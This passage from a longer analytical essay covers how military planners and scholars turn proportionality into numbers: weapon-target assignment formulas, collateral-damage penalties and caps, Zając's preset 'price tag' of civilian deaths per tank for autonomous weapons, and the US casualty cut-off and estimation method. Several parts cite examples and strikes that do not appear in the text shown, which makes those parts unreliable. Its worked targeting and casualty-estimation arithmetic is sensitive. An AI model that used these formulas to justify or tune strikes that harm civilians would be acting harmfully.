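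Zurek and colleagues call the scoring of attacks the key technical and moral challenge, and accept that it may be the most controversial part of their approach. *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), a companion paper, reports an experimental verification of the model, but such an experiment can only check how the software uses the scores it has. According to the Asser Institute (2023), Woodcock, who helped write the working paper on weighting, later concluded that decision-support systems cannot currently make the contextual and value-based judgements that proportionality requires.

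Maathuis (2026) finds that few computational models for military decision support cover automated proportionality assessment, although there are many tools for logistics, targeting and risk analysis.

### The weapon-target assignment problem

Military planners have been scoring targets for much longer, to decide which of their available weapons should go to which targets. This is a standard problem in operations research, the mathematics of using limited resources well, and is called weapon-target assignment. Mobility Engineering's *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments* credits Manne with introducing it to the field in 1958. Much of the research concerns defence, where the weapons are interceptors and the targets are incoming missiles. In the offensive version, the targets are the enemy's assets.

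In the basic formula, which Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, sets out in several forms, each target has a value. If one weapon has a chance h of destroying the target, and n identical weapons are fired at it independently, the value expected to survive is:

value × (1 − h)ⁿ

The planner adds this up over all the targets and looks for the allocation that makes the total as small as possible, without using more weapons than are available.

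Suppose an attacker has two missiles, each with a 60% chance of destroying its target, and can fire at a command post worth 60 points or a radar worth 20. If both missiles go to the command post, it has a 16% chance of surviving, so the expected surviving value is 9.6 for the post plus 20 for the radar, or 29.6. If one missile goes to each target, the expected surviving value is 24 plus 8, or 32. Under the formula the lower total is better, so the attacker fires both missiles at the command post.

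The 60 and the 20 are inputs, and researchers who study the mathematics often don't need to care where they come from. In *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2019), every target has the same value, e², or about 7.4, and every weapon has the same 63% chance of success. The paper calls this a trick that makes the logarithm of a target's value start at 2 and drop by exactly 1 for each weapon fired at it, which keeps the arithmetic in whole numbers. These values are harmless when testing an algorithm, but an army would have to replace all of them.

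The costs in these formulas usually fall on the attacker or defender. One of Norkin's versions adds the price of the weapons fired to the value of the surviving targets and minimises the sum. That only makes sense if a point of target value is worth one unit of money. To avoid choosing an exchange rate, Norkin also describes setting a budget for weapons, finding the best allocation within it, and repeating with other budgets. This gives the planner a Pareto frontier, a list of efficient options where destroying more target value would require spending more.

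The basic formula contains nothing about civilians. If the command post in the example stood next to a full clinic and the radar in an empty field, the formula would still send both missiles to the command post. Some of this literature nevertheless assumes that better allocation will protect civilians. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) claims that advanced assignment algorithms minimise collateral damage by allocating resources well and increasing precision. Greater precision can help, but it does not add civilian harm to the formula.

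### Adding civilians to the formula

Suppose each missile fired at that command post is expected to kill one civilian. A planner could add a penalty to the surviving value for each expected death. Sending both missiles to the post would then score 29.6 plus two penalties, and splitting them would score 32 plus one. If the penalty is more than 2.4 points, splitting the missiles is the better plan. Alternatively, the planner could set a limit of one expected death, which rules out sending both missiles to the post however valuable it is.

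Dillenburger, an Air Force major, used both approaches in his doctoral dissertation at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, *Minimization of Collateral Damage in Airdrops and Airstrikes* (2012). He applied them to the simpler problem of where to aim one weapon at one military target. The centre of the target isn't always the best place to aim. If there is a school just to the east, aiming ten metres to the west might still destroy the target and leave the school out of range.

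In the cost version, Dillenburger gives every civilian object a value, multiplies it by the object's expected damage, and weights the total against the chance of destroying the target. If the objects are people and all have the same value, the formula assigns the same cost to each expected death. He describes the values as typically subjective and based on how much the planners want to avoid hitting each object. The planners must rank a school against a barn and also decide how much both count against the target.

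The limit version has two forms. "Collateral first" discards every aimpoint with more than, say, 10% collateral risk and then picks the one most likely to destroy the target. "Lethality first" requires, say, a 90% chance of destroying the target and then picks the aimpoint with the least collateral risk. Under "lethality first", the limit protects the military objective, so if every aimpoint that achieves 90% would also flatten a school, the formula still picks one of them. *Effect-based weapon-target assignment with minimised collateral damage* (Bogdanowicz, Tolano and Patel, 2016) applies a similar idea to weapon-target assignment. The user specifies the desired effect on each target, such as a kill probability, and the algorithm meets it with as little excess force and collateral damage as possible.

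Whether a strike meets a limit also depends on the damage model used to estimate the harm. The simplest model treats everything within a certain radius as destroyed and everything beyond it as safe. For one weapon, Dillenburger found that at a certain distance from the aimpoint this model gave almost 75% more lethality than two smoother models did. The same aimpoint could therefore fail a 10% limit under one model and pass it under another.

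Leaving out the values means treating different kinds of objects as equally important. Dillenburger discusses an official tool for estimating the danger from supply drops, which can land on people and houses. The tool weighted objects by their size and distance. Its worked example treated lakes and all kinds of buildings alike, so a crate that landed in a lake counted as heavily as one that hit an occupied building of the same size at the same distance. A later tool let planners enter their own weights.

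In *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, Gunneflo and Noll argue that proportionality and military AI both build on cost-benefit analysis, which they trace from American law into American warfare and then into the law of war. This shared basis may explain why the legal rule and the software fit together so easily and why engineers find a formula natural, but it doesn't determine what value the formula should give a death.

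### The same two strikes under three rules

Here are the results for strikes A and B, using invented settings for each rule:

| Rule | Strike A | Strike B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of at most 0.18 | 0.20, forbidden | 0.15, permitted |
| Limit of 5 expected deaths | 2, permitted | 6, forbidden |
| Cost of 5 points per death | 10 − 10 = 0 | 40 − 30 = 10, preferred |

Requiring at most 0.18 deaths per point of advantage is the same as requiring at least 5.6 points per death (1 divided by 0.18), so an army that sets p has in effect set a cost per death. The two rules still differ in how they choose between strikes that pass, because the ratio rule ranks them by ratio and the cost rule ranks them by surplus. Under the ratio rule, the army would choose the lookout post in strike C over the command post in strike B. Under the cost rule, at 5 points per death, it would choose B, because C has a surplus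 of only 1.5.

If the attacker can hold fire and score zero, no cost per death makes A the best choice. When the cost is below 5 points, B has the larger surplus, and when it is above 5, A scores below zero. Somebody who thinks that killing two people for this truck is acceptable, but that killing six for this command post is wrong, can express that view with a limit but not by adjusting the cost.

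But a limit doesn't account for military advantage, so it can't replace the proportionality rule. A limit of 5 would allow a strike that is expected to kill five civilians and achieves almost nothing. Whether an attack passes also depends on what counts as one strike. If the attacker could split B into two strikes, each with an advantage of 20 and 3 expected deaths, both would pass, and six people would still be expected to die. The ratio would be 0.15 whether or not B was split.

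An army could combine the rules. With a ratio of 0.18 and a limit of 5 deaths, it would carry out neither strike. Zurek and colleagues let the commander set a minimum for any value, and a minimum "civilians" score would work as a limit on harm.

### Where the scale starts

Now suppose an analyst adds 10 points to the advantage of both strikes. The expected deaths stay the same:

| Strike | Military advantage | Expected civilian deaths | Deaths per point of advantage |
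|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | 0.10 |
| B | 50 | 6 | 0.12 |

The lowest-ratio rule now selects strike A instead of strike B, although the gap between their advantages is still 30 points. Both strikes now pass the 0.18 test, which previously ruled out A. With a cost of 5 points per death, B still scores 10 points more than A, but A now has a surplus of 10 points instead of breaking even. The limit of 5 deaths gives the same verdicts as before.

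Weapon-target assignment has the same weakness. Adding 10 points to each target raises the command post to 70 and the radar to 30. Sending both missiles to the command post now leaves an expected 41.2 points of surviving target value, while sending one to each target leaves 40, so the formula splits them.

An analyst could have a defensible reason for adding the points. The Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* explains that the Pentagon's Law of War Manual lets a commander assess an attack's advantage "in the full context of the war strategy". If every strike in a campaign helps to keep up pressure on the enemy, the analyst might give each strike 10 points for doing so. In Zurek and colleagues' model, this would add one more narrower value to the list. Whoever draws up the list can therefore make strikes lawful in the model without changing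 p.

Multiplying all the advantage scores by the same number is less dangerous. If A were worth 100 and B 400, their ratios would keep the same order, and the army would need to change p from 0.18 to 0.018 to get the same verdicts. A value of p has no meaning without its scale, so an army couldn't safely use another army's threshold with its own advantage scores.

Expected deaths have an obvious zero. An army could define a zero for advantage by giving no points to an attack that leaves the enemy unaffected, but it would still have to justify the distances between the scores. A commander may be certain that the command post matters more than the truck without being able to say that it matters four times as much. If it matters only three times as much, B's advantage falls to 30, its ratio rises to 0.20, and the strike becomes unlawful under the same threshold.

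## Fixing in advance how many civilian deaths a tank is worth

Every formula so far needs a score for military advantage, and nobody has a good way of producing one. Zając thinks commanders could sometimes skip the score and decide directly how many civilian deaths they would accept for destroying one enemy tank. They would then load that number, which he calls a "price tag", into an autonomous weapon.

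Zając agrees with the sceptics that software without human-level intelligence cannot judge whether harm is excessive. He asks whether people can make that judgement for the weapon in advance, and in which kinds of fighting.

### How the price tag would work

The weapon is sent to find and destroy a certain type of equipment, such as tanks, artillery or air-defence vehicles, within one sector of the front and a limited period. Before it leaves, commanders and their staffs judge how much destroying a typical tank in that sector would help, weigh this against possible civilian harm, and set a limit on civilian deaths per strike. They review the limit every few days. When the weapon finds a tank, it estimates how many civilians the strike would kill and holds fire if the estimate is above the limit.

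Zając doesn't propose a figure for any target. Suppose commanders set the limit for a tank at two civilian deaths, and a tank is parked beside a house where a family of four lives. The weapon may attack if it estimates one death, but not if it estimates that all four will die. It estimates only the collateral damage, which is the part of the proportionality test that Zając regards as physics, and doesn't assess the military advantage.

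Armies already limit civilian harm in advance for planned strikes. A senior officer picks a target and decides how much harm is acceptable, and a pilot carries out the strike within that limit. Zając sees no moral difference if a machine replaces the pilot. It might even remove a bias, because a pilot who wants the strike to go ahead may lower the harm estimate. But fixing in advance how many civilian deaths a tank is worth goes further than a planned strike, since no commander has considered the particular tank that the weapon will hit.

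For that reason Zając restricts it to conventional wars of attrition, in which each side wears down the other's equipment. He would not use it for bridges, headquarters or other targets whose value depends on a larger plan. He thinks senior officers should judge those one at a time, shortly before the strike. He says a rail link will probably matter as much tomorrow as today, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may be worthless within an hour.

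He also sees less need for a preset value where other methods work. In most air and naval combat there are no civilians nearby, so the weapon can be programmed to reject any strike that would cause more than negligible civilian harm. Where the radio link is good, the weapon can send its estimate to a commander and wait for a decision. The preset value is for places where civilians are present and communication is too slow or unreliable.

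### Why it might make the weapon cautious

Zając's main reason is that destroying a working tank weakens the enemy almost anywhere. He follows the legal scholar William Boothby, who holds that an attacker may know in advance the generic advantage of hitting a certain kind of object. A particular tank may be worth much more than this minimum because of where it stands. The weapon can't measure this extra value, so it counts it as zero and doesn't carry out some strikes that a human commander could reasonably order.

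This works only if the price reflects the least valuable tank in the sector. Take three invented tanks, and suppose a commander who could see each of them would accept the following numbers of deaths:

| Tank | Most deaths the commander would accept | With a price of 1 | With a price of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In reserve behind the lines | 1 | Within the commander's limit | Up to 3 deaths too many |
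| Guarding a crossroads | 3 | Within the commander's limit | Up to 1 death too many |
| Shelling a river crossing | 8 | Within the commander's limit | Within the commander's limit |

Valuing every tank at one civilian death, the minimum, never permits more deaths than the commander would, while valuing every tank at four, the average, permits more than the commander would for two of the three tanks.

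Zając's article can be read both ways. It describes the minimum value of such equipment as constant throughout a conflict, but also has commanders updating the value every few days. A constant minimum would hardly need updating that often. Officers who do so will probably base the value on what tanks are currently worth to them, which is closer to an average. An army that wanted the caution Zając promises would have to order its staffs to use the value of the least useful tank.

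Some tanks are worth less than Zając's minimum. If the enemy is about to surrender, destroying another tank gains almost nothing, and he says a commander who knows this should stop using the weapon. Abandoned and broken-down tanks are a more common problem, because a machine will often fail to recognise them as such. Zając replies that soldiers make the same mistake in split-second decisions, and that destroying an abandoned tank at least prevents the enemy from recovering it. He still expects commanders to allow for the error, which in practice would mean permitting fewer civilian deaths per tank wherever there are many wrecks.

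The limit also applies to each tank separately. If it is two deaths per tank, a hundred strikes could kill two hundred civilians without any strike exceeding it, although the hundredth tank may matter far less than the first. Zając mentions a partial remedy from another scholar, Homayounnejad, who suggests programming a target's value to change with the number already destroyed.

None of this helps if the weapon miscounts the people in the house. In a later article, *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, Zając says that opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons must show that the weapons comply with the law, by testing specific models in realistic combat situations. Such tests could reveal a bad harm estimate, but not that two was the wrong number of civilian deaths to accept for destroying a tank.

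### Wagner and the number that goes stale

Markus Wagner, one of the critics Zając answers, says nobody can determine beforehand what destroying a radar installation at a particular moment will be worth. Zając agrees if "beforehand" means before the war or battle begins, but he thinks a commander can often know the value some hours ahead. Artillery shells and torpedoes take time to arrive, so anyone who fires one already relies on a judgement made before impact.

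That comparison shows that some delay is tolerable, but a shell lands within minutes, while a value fixed in advance may stay in force for days. To justify the longer delay, Zając has to rely on his other claim, that the target's minimum value changes slowly. This is plausible for tanks but less so for Wagner's radar, which may be vital while friendly aircraft are approaching and nearly irrelevant once they have changed their route. Zając lists air-defence equipment among his standard targets, so Wagner's example is a problem for him even on his own reading.

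The weapon makes a new estimate of civilian harm for each attack, but the value commanders assigned to the tank stays fixed. If refugees fill the street after the commanders have set that value, the harm estimate should rise and stop the attack, provided the sensors detect them. If the enemy unit gives up in the afternoon, though, the value set that morning still allows the weapon to kill two civilians to destroy a tank that no longer threatens anybody.

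Zając answers that pilots and submariners also lose contact and act on old orders, and that this is no more criminal when a machine does it. That seems right about blame, since the law judges commanders by what they could have known, but it is a weaker argument about risk. A pilot who sees the crew climbing out with their hands up can break off, as Additional Protocol I requires once an attack is plainly excessive. A weapon that can't recognise a surrender will continue the attack, as will every other weapon in the sector with the same preset number.

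An army could reduce this danger by having the number of civilian deaths it allows per tank drop to zero at a fixed hour unless somebody renews it. Zając writes of an "expiry date" for judgements about individually chosen targets, and a number set for a whole class of targets needs one at least as much.

### Doswald-Beck, Amoroso and the single number

Louise Doswald-Beck, who co-edited the Red Cross study of customary law, objects that nobody can say a factory is worth x civilians. Zając accepts that nobody could defend a figure such as 241. But he thinks reasonable people would agree that killing a hundred civilians to destroy a tank is excessive in the vast majority of cases, and that killing one is not excessive in most. If we could not say even that much, he argues, commanders and judges could not apply the proportionality rule.

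This reply refutes the claim that nothing can be said in advance, but it supports a low number of deaths per tank much better than a high one. Zając expects agreement at one death, but fifteen falls in the wide gap between one and a hundred, where he offers no method for choosing a number. He also claims that his scheme could satisfy Haque's stricter demand that an attack be clearly proportionate, but it could do so only if the chosen value were outside that gap.

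Daniele Amoroso objects that price tags trivialise the judgement by making it merely quantitative. Zając grants this for planned strikes on important targets, which is why he wants officers to judge them individually. Destroying tanks is different, he says, because an army makes tens of thousands of such decisions in a war and most of them are similar. The soldiers who now make them often reason quite crudely, for example that the tank might kill them or that the missile costs far less than the tank. Compared with that, using a number that lawyers and staff officers have debated for a morning doesn't seem trivial.

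Zając adds that it is not inhuman to follow a formula that thoughtful people wrote beforehand. Medical staff do it in triage, when they have too many patients to treat at once, and health authorities did it when they decided who should get Covid vaccines first.

The comparison with triage shows that advance rules are not callous in themselves, but it does less to support this particular rule. Triage weighs patients' lives against other patients' lives, and the people who lose out under the rule belong to the group it is meant to help. Zając also mentions decisions about which treatments a state will pay for, which are a closer match because they weigh lives against money. But the taxpayers and patients in those decisions are largely the same people, whereas the family beside the tank has no say in how many civilian deaths it is worth and may gain nothing from the attacker's success.

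Amoroso also objects that a single number leaves out differences among civilians, and he would give some of them, such as children, more weight. Zając rejects that, fearing that any ranking would make the lower-ranked groups look like acceptable targets. Even if Amoroso were right, an army could count a child's death as more than one, so his objection applies only to fixed values that count every civilian death equally.

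Injuries and destroyed homes are harder to handle, because a limit stated in deaths doesn't count them. Zając allows for limits on various kinds of collateral damage, so the commanders might set limits of two deaths, five serious injuries and three destroyed homes. But a strike expected to reach all three limits would still pass, though the combined harm might well be excessive. The proportionality rule expressly covers a combination of harms. To follow it, the commanders would have to decide how many injuries count as much as one death, which would mean assigning weights again.

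### Knock-on effects on civilian services

Amoroso's last objection concerns what lawyers call reverberating effects, the harm that follows when an attack cuts off a service people depend on. Zając gives the example of a strike on a bridge that also damages the power plant next to it. The city loses electricity for a few days, and some people die of treatable illnesses because they can't charge their phones to call an ambulance. He thinks it would be morally callous to leave those deaths out.

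Zając's solution is for staff officers to list power stations, waterworks and similar sites in a database before the mission and restrict attacks near them. They could instruct the weapon to add a large number of deaths for any damage to such a site, or to treat any such damage as disproportionate. He points out that a tank commander may be unable to tell a water purification station from any other building, whereas a computer can look it up at once.

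The outright ban is the safer of his two instructions. To add the right number of deaths, someone would have to know how many people an outage will kill, which depends on the season, how much fuel the hospital has for its generator and whether another plant is still running. Zając says the location of essential infrastructure hardly ever changes, but Gillard's example of the water-treatment plants showed that its importance does.

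However, a ban protects only what the staff have mapped. An unmapped water main under the tank may serve as many households as a listed pumping station. Part of Amoroso's objection therefore still holds, because the weapon can count knock-on effects only where somebody foresaw them. In fairness to Zając, a pilot wouldn't know about the water main either.

### Lives and advantage without a common unit

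These objections leave open whether there is a correct value for the commanders to find. Lives and military advantage have no common measure, and Zając himself calls the problem of comparing them philosophically intractable.

A conscientious commander may be unable to say whether destroying a certain tank would be worth three civilian deaths. If the two were exactly equal in value, reducing the deaths to two ought to settle the matter in favour of the strike. Often she will be just as unsure about two, and philosophers standardly take this to show that the two weren't equal. They disagree about whether there is a balance point she can't see or none at all. Either way, a weapon set to accept up to three deaths for the tank will attack at three and hold fire at four, and no commander could say why the fourth death makes the difference.

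Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar, thinks armed forces have been making this mistake for decades. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (Dorsey, 2025) traces the growth of "quantification logics" from the Vietnam War to today's decision-support systems. Dorsey warns of a "quantification fallacy", the belief that measurable inputs can capture the moral and legal complexity of war. It takes hold when officials treat whatever they can't measure as if it didn't matter. In Vietnam, the US military scored hamlets on measures such as enemy presence, but the scores failed to show what was happening on the ground.

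Dorsey's policy note *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) comes close to explicitly rejecting preset values for civilian deaths. She writes that nobody can determine proportionality in advance "using absolute arithmetic values". Drawing on conversations with senior military legal advisers, she adds that the assessment is difficult on purpose because the stakes are so high. On this view, a commander who agonises over the family in the house is doing what the law requires, and using a number to avoid that agony removes part of the safeguard.

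Dorsey also describes how numbers may affect the people who use them. One danger is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one hears. A commander who has been told "three" may adjust up or down from three instead of first considering the people in the street. Officers who keep following a system's recommendations may lose the ability to judge for themselves. Civilians may also come to seem like data points, which makes their deaths easier to accept. Her main example is the American casualty limit, which at least sends some strikes to a more senior person, whereas nobody would look at individual strikes under Zając's scheme.

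These fears are reasonable, but the evidence for them is indirect. Dorsey supports the point about lost skills with medical research in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after relying on AI. She reports no experiment in which commanders used values fixed in advance. Anchoring could also protect civilians, since an officer who would otherwise have accepted eight deaths might accept fewer if the official limit were one.

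The more serious risk is that people will treat the limit as an allowance. Suppose the limit is three civilian deaths, a strike now would kill two people, and the street will be empty in an hour. A weapon that checks only whether the expected deaths are below the limit will fire at once, just as Arkin's simulated drone bombed the convoy without looking for a way to spare the taxi. Zając expects autonomous weapons to be better than soldiers at taking precautions, partly because an army can accept losing them while they wait. But the designers would have to program these precautions separately, because the limit does nothing to encourage them.

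Taylor Woodcock's criticism, summarised by the Asser Institute, is of software that would itself recommend whether an attack is proportionate. She argues that a machine-learning system assesses each attack by its resemblance to past examples, whereas the law requires each attack to be judged in its own circumstances. She also argues that people can value a life partly because they are mortal.

Much of this argument doesn't apply to Zając, who agrees that software can't judge excessiveness and leaves that judgement to people. But her demand for case-by-case judgement does apply to him, because the commanders who decide how many civilian deaths a tank is worth, though human and mortal, do so before they have seen the case.

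If Gunneflo and Noll are right that the rule has roots in cost-benefit analysis, the temptation to calculate predates computers, and software is not to blame for all of this. Vestner argues in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation* that the military use of AI is now making the law of targeting itself more mechanical.

Unaided human judgement is also unreliable, and critics of autonomous weapons need not claim otherwise. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply to an earlier article by Kevin Jon Heller that, as far as they know, no criticism of the weapons depends on soldiers being mostly good. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that Schwarz and Renic do not dispute how profoundly bias, negative emotions and physical limits distort decisions in combat. If he is right about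 those distortions, the fair comparison is between a value fixed in advance and the judgement of a frightened lieutenant, and the fixed value might lead to fewer deaths. But a lower death toll would not satisfy critics who reject the weapons on principle. Woodcock makes a related point about the law, which she thinks requires a certain quality of decision as well as a good result.

### Implied trade-offs and stated ones

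Defenders of fixed values can reply that a commander makes the trade-off even if she refuses to put a number on it. If she destroys a tank knowing that two civilians will probably die, she has treated the tank as worth at least two deaths, and if she holds fire when eight would die, she has treated it as worth fewer than eight.

Such rough bounds are possible even when the values are incommensurable. Zając asks how many lives it would be right to sacrifice to save Notre Dame from complete destruction. Some people might say one and others ten, but a thousand seems clearly excessive, even without an exchange rate between lives and cathedrals.

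Sometimes there are lives on both sides of the comparison, and then the bounds can be tighter. Zając takes a case from Gary Solis in which an American captain, under fire and with two wounded men, launched missiles at a building he knew held a mother and her child, killing both. The philosopher Thomas Hurka holds that an army should weigh its soldiers' lives against those of enemy civilians at roughly one to one. On that view, the captain's decision was barely acceptable if the two wounded men would otherwise have died. Zając concludes that it would not have been acceptable with two mothers and four children inside.

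An army could try to value tanks in the same way. If destroying a tank in this sector saves two soldiers on average, the tank is worth about two civilian deaths under Hurka's ratio. But as Zając says, commanders can seldom estimate how many people an attack will save. The ratio is also open to dispute.

The defenders are right that decisions to strike imply trade-offs, and that some trade-offs accept plainly too many deaths. It doesn't follow that an army may fix one trade-off in advance and apply it to every tank. Suppose the same commander later accepts nine deaths to stop a tank that is shelling a crowded town, but refuses to accept even one to destroy a tank whose crew is walking away. All four of her decisions may be reasonable, but no single number of acceptable deaths per tank would produce them all.

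The trade-off implied by past strikes may also be a bad one. Zając cites other scholars who hold that commanders tend to overestimate the advantage of the moves they favour, and to value their own troops above enemy civilians. A staff that derived its trade-off from past strikes would write those biases into its rules for future strikes. Zurek and colleagues' suggestion that researchers infer weights from many past cases has the same problem.

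A better argument for stating the number is that other people can then object to it. A lawyer or a minister who sees "fifteen civilians per tank" in an order can demand a lower figure before anybody dies. They can't do that if the trade-off exists only in a commander's head. Zając quotes the legal scholar Judith Gardam, who observes that imprecision in the rule favours the military at the expense of civilians.

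If the enemy learns that the limit for a tank is three civilian deaths, it can keep a tank safe from these weapons by putting four civilians beside it. Using civilians as shields is unlawful, but a known limit would reward it. An army would therefore want to keep the number secret, and then only people with access to its orders could object.

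## The United States limit on expected civilian deaths per strike

The American limit is called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. The US military has kept most of these values secret, but published instructions and press reports show how they have worked. If the expected civilian deaths exceed the limit, the officer in charge has to ask somebody more senior, who may still approve the strike, whereas Zając's price tag would rule it out.

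Before anyone can apply the cut-off, an analyst has to estimate casualties from the buildings around the target. The method comes from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an instruction to all the armed services that was revised under the same title (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2015). The trade publication Defense Daily reports that commands now use a later, classified edition, so parts of the method may have changed.

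### The no-strike list and the five levels

Planners begin with a list of places they may not target. Its core is the most sensitive sites, such as hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps, prisons and dams. A second category, which may also be on the list, covers homes, shops, power stations and any building whose use is unidentified. The defense secretary or the president can change the categories for a particular operation.

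The list doesn't protect a school from a bomb aimed at a tank parked next to it. The ordinary proportionality rule applies in that case. Arkin's simulated drone applied a stricter rule to hospitals. A listed hospital can also become a target if the enemy stores weapons there and ignores a warning.

The analyst then works through up to five levels. At each of the first four, the analyst draws a zone around the target whose radius depends on the weapon and how the attacker will use it. If the zone contains no civilians or civilian buildings, the estimate is "low" and the analysis normally stops. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level.

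| Level | What the analyst considers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory |
| 2 | Precision-guided weapons in general |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuse |
| 4 | A particular warhead, usually set to explode underground or inside the target, and the type of building nearby |
| 5 | How many civilians the attack will probably kill or injure |

The later levels usually allow a smaller zone because they restrict the attack more tightly. For example, burying a bomb before it explodes reduces flying fragments, and moving the aimpoint can put a house outside the zone. These restrictions can also make the attack more likely to fail or put the attacker's own forces at greater risk, so the method involves trade-offs even before anyone estimates casualties.

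A strike rated "low" can still seriously wound people. For the first three levels, the radius is the distance at which a person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. If twenty people are standing just beyond it, each with a 9% chance, about two of them will be seriously wounded on average, yet the analyst can still record the strike as low without estimating casualties. At level 4, the threshold is less than 1% structural damage to nearby buildings. Somebody decided that these risks were acceptable, and that decision applies to every strike that uses the method.

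Some targets need a casualty estimate even if the radius is clear. They include "dual-use" targets, which serve both civilians and the military, and targets where the enemy is using civilians as involuntary human shields.

### How a building becomes a number

The formula for each building is:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

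The number of people per 1,000 square feet comes from a table for the region. The table has rows for building types, such as schools, hospitals, restaurants and apartment blocks, and columns for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. The cells are blank in the published 2009 edition because each regional command has to supply its own figures. The table separates middle-class homes from slums by how crowded they are, and each person counts the same.

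The casualty factor is 1 for people outdoors and for people in a building that is partly or wholly within the inner half of the radius. If only the outer half reaches the building, the factor is 0.25, which means the analyst assumes that the attack will harm a quarter of the people in the affected area.

Suppose a tank is parked near an apartment block and a school. The block measures 60 by 50 feet and has three floors, so it has 9,000 square feet of floor space, of which 40% is within the radius. The school measures 100 by 50 feet and has two floors, with 30% of its 10,000 square feet within the radius. The dimensions and the occupancy figures below are invented:

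| Building | Affected area (sq ft) | People per 1,000 sq ft, day / night | Casualty factor | Day estimate | Night estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment block | 3,600 | 1 / 3 | 1 | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| School | 3,000 | 20 / 0 | 0.25 | 15 | 0 |
| Total, rounded up | | | | 19 | 11 |

Small changes in the assumptions can change the estimate a lot. If the apartment block were just outside the inner half of the radius, with the same area affected, its casualty factor would fall to 0.25 and the night estimate would drop from 11 to 3. If relatives fleeing another district had moved in, raising the night density from three people per 1,000 square feet to five, the estimate would rise from 11 to 18.

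Under the 2009 edition, the total covers people "injured or killed", so a broken leg counts as much as a death. It doesn't count property damage, so the school, which is empty at night, adds nothing to the total then, even if the bomb wrecks it.

The total also depends on whom planners count. The method leaves out passers-by and passing cars unless planners have reliable information about them. The 2009 edition also excludes voluntary human shields, on the grounds that they are taking part in the fighting, but includes shields whose status is unknown.

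The 2015 revision changed the count for large dual-use buildings. If 40 workers are spread evenly through a power station and half the building lies within the radius, the estimate under the 2009 rules would be 40, because everyone in the building counted. Under the 2015 rules it would be 20. The same attack could therefore fall below a cut-off of 30 even though the cut-off had not changed.

### What the cut-off decides

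Adams (2017), a US Army major writing about the protection of wounded fighters, describes the limit as the maximum number of possible civilian casualties that a decision-maker has the authority to approve. The number appears in the rules of engagement for each operation. Those rules, and any other policy from the defense secretary or the president, determine who can approve which strikes.

In the example, a cut-off of 15 would allow the commander to attack the tank at night but not by day, and the analyst would mark the target "night attack only". Neither attack would meet a cut-off of 10, so the target would be "high", and the defense secretary or the president would decide unless they had delegated the decision.

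The cut-off does not determine whether the strike is lawful. The Joint Chiefs said in 2009 that the method neither limits nor increases anyone's duties under the law of war. An attack below the cut-off can still be excessive, and one above it can be proportionate, for example if the tank's crew is about to fire on a crowded shelter.

The method does not require an estimate for tank cannon, machine guns or many of the guns and rockets that aircraft fire directly at a target. It is also not meant to stop a commander from responding to a fleeting target or acting in self-defence. The law of war still applies in these cases, but there may be no estimate to compare with the cut-off.

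### The numbers from Iraq to the Islamic State

Adams gives a cut-off of 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which he attributes to the lower priority placed on central control early in the war. Some accounts put it at 29, perhaps because they use the highest number that did not need approval. Michael Gordon of the *New York Times* reported in July 2003 that commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval if they expected a strike to kill more than 30 civilians. Commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes, and all were approved.

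By 2009 the cut-off in Afghanistan was one expected civilian death, according to Adams. Central Command's headquarters in Florida gave approval until 2008, and the defense secretary did after 2009. The change fits the strategy of the time. General Stanley McChrystal, who had signed the 2009 instruction as director of the Joint Staff, took command in Afghanistan that June and restricted air strikes on homes because he thought killing civilians was losing the war. Wright made the same argument for restraint in counterinsurgency.

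The figures for the campaign against the Islamic State group are less certain because they come from unnamed officials. *USA Today* reported in April 2016 that the Pentagon had loosened its rules and was allowing strikes in some areas that might cause 10 civilian casualties. That January, CNN had reported that commanders were prepared to accept as many as 50 for an attack on a building in Mosul where the group kept cash. Raising the limit because of a building's contents comes close to setting how many civilian deaths the target is worth, since the limit then reflects the target's value as well as the commander's rank.

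Even where the limit was lower, commanders had some leeway. According to Defense Daily, Lloyd Austin, who led Central Command in the early years of that campaign, was known for giving flexibility to officers who wanted to strike but were held back by the limit.

President Barack Obama set a different kind of limit in May 2013 for drone strikes and other attacks outside areas of active hostilities. He required "near certainty" before a strike that it would kill or injure no civilians. This restricts the probability of harm, whereas the cut-off restricts the estimated number of casualties. A strike with a 5% chance of killing 20 civilians has an expected toll of one, so it would pass a cut-off of one. It might not pass Obama's test, because the policy didn't say what percentage counted as near certainty.

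The stricter wording could not protect civilians when officials did not know they were there. In January 2015, a strike on an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghanistan-Pakistan border killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. The White House said officials had no reason to believe either man was there. Later presidents rewrote the policy, and press reports in February 2025 described a new directive that relaxed the limits on strikes outside conventional war zones.

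### A ceiling that becomes an allowance

The best argument for a cut-off is that it makes political leaders decide, before the bombing starts, how much civilian harm they will accept without being asked again. Sarah Holewinski, then Washington director of Human Rights Watch, told Defense Daily that such numbers were "critical for ensuring that there is some conversation around civilian casualties" and that nothing would force that conversation without something like them.

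A shared cut-off also keeps two squadrons in the same campaign from working to very different standards, provided they use the same occupancy tables. It can restrain commanders too. With a cut-off of one, an officer in Afghanistan who expected an air strike to harm four people had to persuade someone in Washington that the target was worth it.

Critics answer that the cut-off can become an allowance. The method's wording encourages this, because at level 5 any estimate at or below the cut-off makes the target "low". With a cut-off of 30, a strike expected to kill or injure 29 civilians would carry the same label as one expected to harm nobody.

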